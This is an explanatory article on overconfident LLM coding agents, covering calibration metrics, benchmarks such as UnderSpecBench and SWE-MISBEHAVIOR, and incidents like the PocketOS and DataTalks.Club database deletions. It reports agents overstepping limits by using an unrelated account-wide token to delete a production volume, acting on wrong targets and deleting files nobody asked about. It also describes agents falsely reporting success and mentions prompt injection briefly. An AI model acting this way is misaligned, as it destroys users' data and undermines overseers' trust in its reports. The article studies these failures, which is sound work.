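# Overconfidence in LLM coding agents: how confident plans go wrong and what follows

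## What a coding agent does and what overconfidence means

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs shell commands, edits files or calls other programs, reads the results, and repeats this until it writes a closing message. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are commercial examples. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs and write features, and increasingly to run servers and databases. An agent is overconfident when it appears more sure of its work than its success rate justifies. A user can ignore a wrong answer in a chat, but a wrong command changes files or data in ways that may be hard to reverse, as Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*.

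### The agent loop

The model only produces text. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a second program, the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, including standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and executes the commands that the model requests, within the permissions that the user has granted. The environment is everything those commands can read or change, such as files, databases, servers and accounts.

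*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small task through the loop. A user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`, the file that introduces a software project. The harness adds this request to a prompt that already gives the current folder, the type of shell and the folders the agent may write to. The model returns a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In further rounds, the agent can read other files and write the edit. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes the user a message, in this case saying that it has added the diagram. The full sequence of actions and outputs is called the trajectory.

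The basic loop of a coding agent is simple, and *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the complete loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code. The basic loop does not check a command against the facts before running it, and the closing message is generated text like the rest of the model's output. The model also keeps nothing between runs, so anything the agent learned about a server yesterday is lost unless a file or the prompt records it.

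Users can set the harness to ask for approval before every action, to approve low-risk edits automatically, or to never ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that with the last setting, the agent's own judgment is the only check before an instruction has an irreversible effect.

### What a script takes for granted

Every script has preconditions, statements that must be true for it to do what its author wants. The term comes from program verification, which checks that any input satisfying a precondition P leads to an output satisfying a postcondition Q (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026, *StateMirror*). One example is a three-line script that refills the test database of a web shop built with Django, a Python framework.

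```
cd /srv/shop
./manage.py flush --no-input
./manage.py loaddata samples.json
```

The first line enters the project's folder, the second deletes all data in the database without asking for confirmation, and the third loads sample data. The script is right only if the folder exists, the settings in it point to the test server, nobody needs the data now in the database, and the sample file fits the current tables. The script looks the same whether the agent checked these conditions, inferred them or assumed them. The agent may have checked that the folder exists by listing it. It may have inferred the server from a settings file named `test.py`, which is reasonable evidence, though the file could still contain the address of the live server. And it may have assumed that nobody needs the data, without any relevant output in the trajectory.

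Calling a precondition a "belief" of the agent is shorthand for saying that the plan works only if the precondition is true. It implies nothing about a mind. Shan and colleagues formalize this by writing φ(*a*) for the set of statements that an action *a* depends on, and *s* for the state of the environment just before the action. *H*(*a*, *s*) is the set of statements in φ(*a*) that are false in *s*. If this set is not empty, they call the action a hallucinated tool call. In one of their examples, the agent imports `textual.src` from a project whose folder path is `src/textual`.

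An import like that fails at once, and the error message gives the agent a chance to recover. A false belief about the server gives no such chance, because the script above empties a live database without an error, just as it would a test one. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) uses the term silent failure for a plausible but incorrect effect that raises no error. For example, an edit that locates its target by line number works only if nothing above that line has moved. In the paper's benchmark, a shift of one line made such edits corrupt 99.1% of the files. Even a missing folder can do harm, because a shell script by default continues after a failed line. If `cd` fails while the agent is in another Django project's folder, the second line deletes that project's data.

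Oh and colleagues give two reasons why the agent does not know these things. Users state goals and leave the details implicit in their environments, and the model did not learn those details in training. Checking helps only if the agent thinks to check the right thing. In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, and both are correct. Neither check tests the precondition that everyone on the list came, which was false because one guest had cancelled by message.

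### Three things that go by the name of confidence

The first is a property of the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) summarises these probabilities for a piece of code by either their mean or their product. A line of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.91 each has a mean of 91% but a product of about 15%. Neither number is the probability that the code works. The paper gives an example of a line that GPT-3.5, by now an old model, completed with a mean token probability of 91% and that contained a known bug. Across the thousands of lines that GPT-3.5 completed with a mean above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

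Stated confidence is the probability a model gives when asked for it. In one prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question and its earlier answer and chooses one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). For a coding agent, stated confidence concerns a whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that an agent using a given model succeeds at a given task, conditional on the information available at the time. That information may be the task description alone, a half-finished trajectory or a finished code change, so one task can have several stated confidences.

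An observer can also infer confidence from what an agent does. Suppose a check takes one minute and would catch a certain mistake that would take 1,000 minutes to repair. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the chance of the mistake is below one in 1,000, so an agent that skips it acts as if it were more than 99.9% sure that the mistake is absent. The agent itself may have made no such estimate. Observers also infer confidence from tone. "The bug is fixed" sounds more certain than "this should fix the bug", though both can accompany the same edit. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treats such assertiveness as a signal to the user that numerical estimates leave out.

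Token probability, stated confidence and conduct can disagree because they measure different things. Token probability reflects how common a piece of text is in its context. The command `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder of generated files, is very common, so it can get a high probability even in the rare project that keeps something valuable in that folder. Stated confidence is also generated text, and the wording of the question affects it. Conduct depends partly on instructions. An agent whose prompt forbids questions will not ask any, even if it would report low confidence.

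*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probabilities of their answer tokens on eight classification tasks. On individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation was low partly because instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, often put both numbers close to the maximum, leaving little variation to correlate.

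*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well stated confidence and token probability predict both whether a model's answer is right and whether the model will commit to it. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, and only then was told to choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models without a reasoning mode, stated confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one in 51 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, the question set and the rating scale. Token probability did so in 62 to 80%. On the ten-phrase rating scale, stated confidence predicted the later choice to show the answer better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 13 percentage points; for token probability the difference was about 2. Stated confidence therefore seems to carry information about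 whether the model will show an answer, beyond whether that answer is right.

Research on the internals of these models also shows that stated confidence and token probability can differ. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the model's internal state just after an answer explains up to 38% of the variance in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. Token probability isn't always the better measure. Earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which measure does better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers stay the same. All of this work concerns question answering, so it doesn't establish how much the two measures differ in an agent with a shell.

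### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measures compare stated confidence with outcomes. Let an agent attempt *n* tasks, let *c*ᵢ be its stated confidence on task *i*, and let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus the success rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

A gap of zero is a weak demand, since too much confidence on some tasks can offset too little on others. Calibration asks for agreement at every level: among all the tasks on which the agent claims 80%, 80% should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups *S*₁ to *S*ₘ of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and success rate in each, and averages these distances with weights for group size:

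$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{|S_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}(S_k) - \text{mean confidence}(S_k)\,\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at order. It is the pairwise figure from Kumaran's experiment, the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half:

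$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, claims 80% confidence on each, and succeeds at four. The gap between its confidence and its success rate is 40 points. All predictions fall into one group, so ECE is 0.40. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the sum is 4.0 and the Brier score, averaged over ten tasks, is 0.40. AUROC is 0.5 because the agent gave every task the same confidence. Suppose instead that the agent claims 90% on the four successes and 70% on the six failures. The table compares both cases with a forecaster that predicts 40% every time.

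| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten tasks | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the four successes, 70% on the six failures | 38 points | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1 |
| 40% on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

In the second row the ranking is perfect. A user who knew to use 80% as the cutoff would accept the four good results and reject the six bad ones. A user who took the numbers at face value would accept all ten and expect about eight successes. The gap between average confidence and the success rate is 38 points, almost the same as in the first row and equal to the gap Kaddour and colleagues measured when GPT-5.2-Codex assessed finished code changes. The forecaster in the third row is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. An agent can therefore be good at ranking or calibration without being good at the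 other.

The Brier score combines the two. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the success rate (Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). This gives 0.16 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.40 for the first row and 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298 for the second. The second agent is worse calibrated than the first and scores better only because it separates likely successes from likely failures. Both still score worse than the constant forecaster (0.24), which Spiess and colleagues use as the baseline for a forecast without skill.

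ECE has its own weakness, because its value depends on how someone chooses to group the predictions. Putting all ten predictions of the second row into one wide group lowers ECE from 0.46 to 0.38, with no change in the agent. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can reverse how methods rank.

They also warn against calculating confidence in a whole task from confidence in its steps. If two steps each succeed half the time and the stated confidence in each is 50%, both forecasts are calibrated, and multiplying them gives 25% for the task. But if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. Steps in a script often share a precondition in this way, so when the belief about the server is false, every later command that relies on it goes wrong.

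### Error, deception, disobedience and attack

Overconfidence is a kind of error, but an agent can also do damage through deception, knowing rule-breaking or an outsider's attack. An agent makes an honest error when it acts on a false belief and its messages match that belief. It deceives when it misleads the user despite having evidence to the contrary, such as by claiming that the tests passed after reading output that shows they failed. It knowingly breaks a rule when the rule is in its prompt and its own reasoning applies the rule to the action, but it acts anyway. In an attack, usually called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or bug report, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Ji and colleagues similarly exclude malicious requests and prompt injection to study users who mean no harm but don't specify which object to change or how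 far to go.

One incident can contain several of these. Suppose the user of the web shop has forbidden any change to the live server, but the agent mistakes it for the test server and runs the script, unknowingly breaking the rule. The next output shows the live server's name, but the agent still loads the sample data. It has either knowingly broken the rule or failed to use the output. It then falsely reports that the test database is ready. Whether the report is also deceptive depends on whether the agent had realized it was on the live server. If an outsider had written in the settings file that this server was disposable, the first mistake was both an error and the result of an attack.

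An investigator can use the trajectory to untangle such a case by comparing each action with the outputs that arrived before it. However, the presence of an output in the prompt does not prove that the agent used it. The remedies also differ. Checking the server's name before the second line would have prevented the deletion, but it would not stop an agent from misreporting what it has read.

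## Acting on the wrong target

A command's target is the object it changes. When a user asks an agent to remove "the old branch" or to fix something "on staging", the agent has to turn that description into an exact branch name, server address or disk ID. If it picks the wrong target, the command usually runs without an error, because that object exists too.

### From a phrase to an identifier

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old payments branch of a web shop's code. A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the program that stores the project's history. No branch has that exact name, so the agent lists the branches with the date of each one's latest change and finds three that could fit.

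```
payments-old       28 September 2026
payments-v1        11 March 2025
payments-legacy    2 November 2024
```

The word "old" suggests the first branch, the dates suggest the third, and the second fits if the user meant the version that a newer one replaced. The agent picks the first and runs `git push origin --delete payments-old`, which removes the branch from the shared server, along with a colleague's work from last week.

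The agent's listing confirmed that `payments-old` exists, but the other two branches exist too. To tell them apart, the agent needed different evidence, such as whether the main code already contains a branch's changes, or an answer from the user. Instead, it relied on a match between a word and a name. Once the name is in a command, nothing shows that it was a guess, and later steps can copy it from the trajectory as if the user had typed it. Ji and colleagues describe this pattern in their experiment logs, where agents given an instruction that fits several objects infer a plausible one from the local context and act on it without confirming.

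A question saves time when asking it takes less time than the repair work it prevents on average. If there is a 30% chance that the agent has picked the wrong branch, and restoring a branch takes an hour, acting without asking leads to an average of 18 minutes of repair work, much longer than a one-line question takes. If nobody could restore the branch, a much smaller doubt would justify asking. An agent that weighed the time needed to ask against the likely damage would therefore become more careful as the effects of a mistake reached further and became harder to undo.

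An agent needs more steps to work out what a word like "staging" refers to. Developers try out changes on staging, a copy of the system, before they release them to production, the system that customers use. The word can cover a settings file, a server, a database, a disk and several passwords, and the agent has to find the right one of each. The name of a settings file does not guarantee which server it points to, and a cloud provider's ID for a disk is often a random string that does not show what the disk is for. An agent that starts in a staging folder and follows references from file to file can end up in production without any single step looking wrong.

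### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume, a virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. The company's founder, Crane, published the fullest account on X a day later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

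According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which required an API token, a string that works like a password for programs that send requests to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, its own backups.

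The request contained an ID beginning with `3d2c42fb` but not the word "staging" or "production". The plan would work only if the volume belonged to staging, nothing outside staging depended on it, and deleting it fixed the mismatch. The token worked, which showed that Railway would accept the request but gave no evidence about the volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether several environments shared the volume. This reply is the only evidence for the staging assumption, and a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced its action. The actions are better supported, since Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on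 a production volume. The token had access to the entire account, the widest level Railway offers.

Accounts differ on what the agent had been told to do. Crane says the mismatch came up during some other, routine task, while the Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes fixing the mismatch as the task. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. This may be consistent with the other accounts, since an agent with a staging task and an account-wide token can reach live systems. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes the instruction. Both write that the agent decided on the deletion on its own, and Railway had no obvious reason to confirm this for a customer who was publicly blaming it. Crane's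 version is the best available, though he had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it.

PocketOS got its data back, but Crane wrote his post before the recovery. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday morning, the rental companies' customers arrived to pick up cars, but their bookings were gone. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data (reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS is running again with all its data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, attributes the restoration to both sides. Jacobs's report that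 data from the months since the old backup was permanently lost is therefore out of date.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the recovery used, but does say that the same deletion in Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours before taking effect. The agent's mistake about the target therefore did its damage partly because the agent did not use the dashboard.

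### Targets that the command does not name

Some commands read their target from a file instead of naming it. Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases, keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. In February 2026, this command wiped the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers online data engineering courses, as its owner describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026).

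Grigorev wanted Claude Code to set up a new website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had it reuse the course platform's Terraform setup, although the agent advised him to keep the two separate. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources and stopped the command, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete nothing else.

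While the agent was doing so, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Later the agent wrote that it could not finish the job with Amazon's tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This would have been a sensible way to remove the duplicates if the state file had not been replaced. But the old file listed the platform's production resources, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers.

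By unpacking the archive, the agent had changed what the command would do. The user's instruction was clear, so vague wording cannot explain the mistake. Grigorev also read the proposal, found it logical and let it run. Amazon restored the database 24 hours later from a snapshot that he could not see in his own account, and a single table in it held 1,943,200 rows. He blames himself for delegating such commands and for relying on backups whose recovery he had not fully tested.

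*Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes a case from 28 July 2026, based on one Reddit user's posts, in which a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website so that it could repair the schema, the definition of the database's tables. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma whose name suggests a harmless comparison. But to plan a change, the versions of Prisma then common could require a second database, the shadow database, on which they replayed all earlier changes. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article from Prisma's makers, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking, because that database is supposed to be disposable. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address,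 so Prisma wiped the live database.

Prisma emptied all 22 tables. It then began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of schema changes, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Two tables that the folder did not cover disappeared altogether. The loss was small in the end. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* cites later comments in which the developer said the site had almost no users, only 21 pages lacked a backup, and he had regenerated those pages. These articles retell the developer's own posts, so several of them are no stronger evidence than one.

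Madden argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" and blames the tools. Another case in the same article gives this some support. A request to change one field of a schema ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings file pointed to production and the tool did not check. However, Prisma is promoting a new version that works without a shadow database. In the July case, the tool made a wrong address very damaging, but the agent supplied the address. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the same model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted the contents.

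### How UnderSpecBench tests vague instructions

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents pick the wrong target and which part of an instruction matters most. Single incidents cannot show either. The benchmark's 69 task families come from DevOps, the combined work of developing software and keeping it running. They include deleting stale branches, rolling back a release on staging and silencing a known alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

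For each family, the benchmark varies the wording of the instruction along three axes. Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully specified action to wording that leaves the user's wishes open. Target certainty also has four, from a unique full name to phrases like "the old one" that match several objects. Blast radius has two, with the action described as taking place on either a contained system or a shared or production system. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The researchers wrote the most explicit version of each task by hand and produced the other 31 by mechanically substituting phrases. The environment, the tools and the accepted action stay the same, so a difference in behaviour between versions should come from the wording.

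Each run takes place in an isolated container that holds the project's files and tools. Some of the tools are real, including Git, and others are imitations that reproduce the original's commands and error messages. The agent can act without anyone's approval. Afterwards, a program compares the state of the environment with its state before the run. It records whether the agent performed the intended action on the intended object (*I*), whether it changed a wrong object (*W*), and whether it went beyond the necessary scope (*O*). The last can happen even on the right object, for example when a command deletes more than it has to. Over a set of *n* runs, the two main rates are

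$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[I_r \wedge \neg W_r \wedge \neg O_r] \qquad \text{overstep} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[W_r \vee O_r]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Every run in which the agent acted counts as one or the other. An agent that closes the right issue and a wrong one as well has overstepped, although a test that looked only for the closed issue would pass it.

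The study covers five combinations of harness and model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. In the table, every column except the last gives percentages of all scored runs. The last column is calculated from the safe success and overstep columns.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad | Overstep | Overstep, as a share of runs that acted |
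|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 58 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 56 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 56 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 68 |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%. The lower range is how often a user who sends one of these instructions can expect a violation, and the higher range shows how far to trust an agent once it has acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most runs with a violation because it acted in 83% of runs, while Haiku acted in about half.

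These percentages don't predict how often agents cause damage at a company, because the benchmark uses deliberately vague instructions and removes human approval. Two of the three models are also small, cheap versions, while the incidents above involved larger ones. Those incidents show that large models can also choose the wrong target, but not how often they do. The benchmark also covers only errors that follow from vague instructions. In the PocketOS case the agent apparently chose the operation on its own, and at DataTalks.Club a clear instruction failed because of a changed file.

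### What made agents miss

The next table shows the results for the most explicit and the vaguest level of each axis, pooled over the five combinations. The columns after the first count only runs in which the agent acted. Wrong targets and excessive scope often occur together, so the columns can total more than 100%.

| Change in the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
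|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: unique name → several matches | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent: explicit → vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius: contained → shared or production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets did the most harm. They made agents hold back in some runs, but far too few to offset the fall in accuracy. Multiplying the columns gives rough rates over all runs. Oversteps rose from about 23% with a unique name to about 54% with the vaguest phrases, while safe successes fell from about 48% to about 5%. DeepSeek-v4, which almost never stopped, has the most weight in these pooled figures. Claude Code with Haiku was the most cautious, but it still acted in 36.4% of runs with the vaguest phrases, compared with 81.3% for DeepSeek-v4.

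Part of the collapse is due to the scoring. The benchmark accepts one action on one object per task, even when the instruction fits several objects equally well. An agent that guesses among four equal candidates will be wrong three times in four, however capable it is. The 8.6% is therefore a poor measure of skill at finding targets, but better evidence that agents readily act when the instruction does not contain the answer. A defensible alternative can also be marked wrong, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and people could disagree about the minimal scope of a few tasks.

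Unclear intent mattered less than a missing target name. Agents could often work out what the user wanted done if the target had a unique name, but when the name was missing, they could not recover it from the instruction.

When the instruction mentioned a shared or production system, agents acted about as often and made about as many mistakes, and refusals rose only from 0.5 to 1.0% of runs. By the comparison above, they should have acted less, because mistakes do more harm in production. Two features of the design weaken this result. The blast radius changed only in the wording, so an agent that inspected the environment found the same files and services either way. The vaguer levels of intent also contained cues that suggested production, so some of the drop in action from 72.3 to 58.5% as intent became vaguer may have been a response to danger.

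The share of runs that went too far also varied widely with the kind of system. It ranged from 14.4 to 37.6% on seven of the nine groups of tasks, where the agent changes a single object such as an issue, a file or a branch. It was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Those two groups involve shared settings, such as routing rules or quotas, so a change meant for one service can affect others. The 77.2% figure is only a rough guide, because the paper lists seven task families in that group in one place and counts three in another.

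### When agents asked

An agent that stops can ask the user which object they mean, refuse, or end with a plan or a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Ji and colleagues used another language model to sort the final messages of agents that had not acted. A human who labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model on 85 and found seven unclear.

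Refusals were rare, at most 2.5% of runs for any combination. Some models often asked questions. Haiku did so in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. Questions became more frequent as the target became vaguer, which is where they were most needed. The pattern differed on the other axes. As intent became less clear, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs. The paper attributes this to how easy it is to find a question to ask. When the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but a vague wish or a dangerous setting does not suggest a particular question.

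How often a model asks also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a dedicated tool for it, and they recommend choosing a harness with such a tool. They did not test this by adding or removing the tool, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

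The additional questions did not make this model safer. It overstepped in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and it changed a wrong object slightly more often in Codex. It succeeded safely in 15.5% of runs in Codex, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The benchmark gives no credit for a good question, and in real use an answer could have turned many of these runs into successes. But the model still guessed wrong about as often, so it does not seem to have asked the extra questions in the runs where it would otherwise have changed the wrong thing.

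## False assumptions about files, commands and packages

An agent can choose the right target and still be wrong about what it contains or what a command will do to it. For example, the web shop script from the first section empties the test database and then loads `samples.json`. The agent may not know that this file holds real customers' orders, either because it never opened the file or because it mistook the orders for invented ones. The agent's clean-up command may delete linked folders on Windows but not on Linux. The command that empties the database may have failed, leaving old data mixed with new. The script may also need a package (a published bundle of reusable code) whose name the model made up.

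### Files the agent has not read

Suppose the user asks the agent to move the function `price_with_tax` from `cart.py` to a new file, `tax.py`. The agent opens `cart.py`, moves the function and reports that it has finished. But `checkout.py`, which the agent never opened, still imports the function from `cart.py`, so the shop's checkout page stops working. Searching the project for the function's name would have listed `checkout.py`.

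*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 small tasks, many of them like this one, and reports how each agent did on 1,000 of the tasks. The tasks use 115 real projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tasks build on an older dataset that records which other code each function uses, so the researchers could list in advance the files an agent should read.

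In 600 of the 1,000 tasks, the agent has to write the missing body of a function from its docstring, a short description in the code of what the function does. In another 200, it has to delete a file, move a function, or find and delete a file that does not belong in its folder. For this last kind, the researchers move a file from one project into a folder with two to nine source files in another. The stray file's imports then no longer resolve, so an agent can identify the file by reading them. In the remaining 200 tasks, the agent has to run or test a function without changing the project more than necessary.

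Programs compare the files before and after each run. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, goes through the log and flags the run if the agent didn't read a required file or opened an unnecessary one. On 200 runs, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 96.5% of the time. When it judged whether the agent had completed the task, it matched them only 72% of the time.

The table gives percentages of runs for four of the ten combinations of harness and model. Smolagents, OpenHands and Agno are open-source harnesses.

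| Harness and model | Wrong files read, writing code | Wrong files read, file tasks | Wrong files read, running and testing | Task failed, running and testing | Docstring changed, writing code | Unrequested deletion, file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 31.5 | 59.3 | 16.5 |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 27.0 | 51.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
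| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 73.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents misinterpret dependencies, the other code that a piece of code relies on, in up to 98.5% of cases. This figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash in Agno on the running and testing tasks, 97.5% of which it failed. The figure therefore describes an agent that could do very little with its harness, which is a different problem from a capable agent skipping a file.

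Claude Code shows the opposite pattern. The judge flagged its reading in 73.5% of the running and testing tasks but counted only 0.5% of the tasks as failures, so in at least 73% of runs it completed the task after reading the wrong set of files. In some of these runs it may have read more files than it needed, which takes extra time but rarely does harm. In others it may have missed a file that didn't matter. The measure does not distinguish between reading too much and reading too little.

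The researchers' inspection of the logs is better evidence that agents read too little. They found that some agents wrote functions without opening the files those functions depend on, and some moved a function but missed the files that used it. Others deleted the wrong file from a folder because they had not analysed the imports.

Agents also made changes that nobody had asked for. The abstract reports that they modified user inputs in 50.5% of cases, but that figure is for GPT-5 in smolagents, and the same model reached 59.3% in OpenHands. In the code-writing tasks, this measure covers only the docstring, since the agent is supposed to write the rest of the function, and a reworded docstring is usually just a nuisance. Deletions matter more. On the file tasks, agents deleted at least one file without being asked in 3.5 to 24% of runs, depending on the combination of model and framework.

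On the running and testing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands modified unrelated files in 30% of runs. In 53%, it made unnecessary changes to the environment, typically by installing packages or running `git checkout`, which can replace files with older versions. Claude Code left unrequested files in 79% of runs, though new test scripts do little damage. None of these rates shows that the agent believed something false. An agent may install a package because it wrongly assumes that the project lacks it, or because similar tasks in its training data began with an installation.

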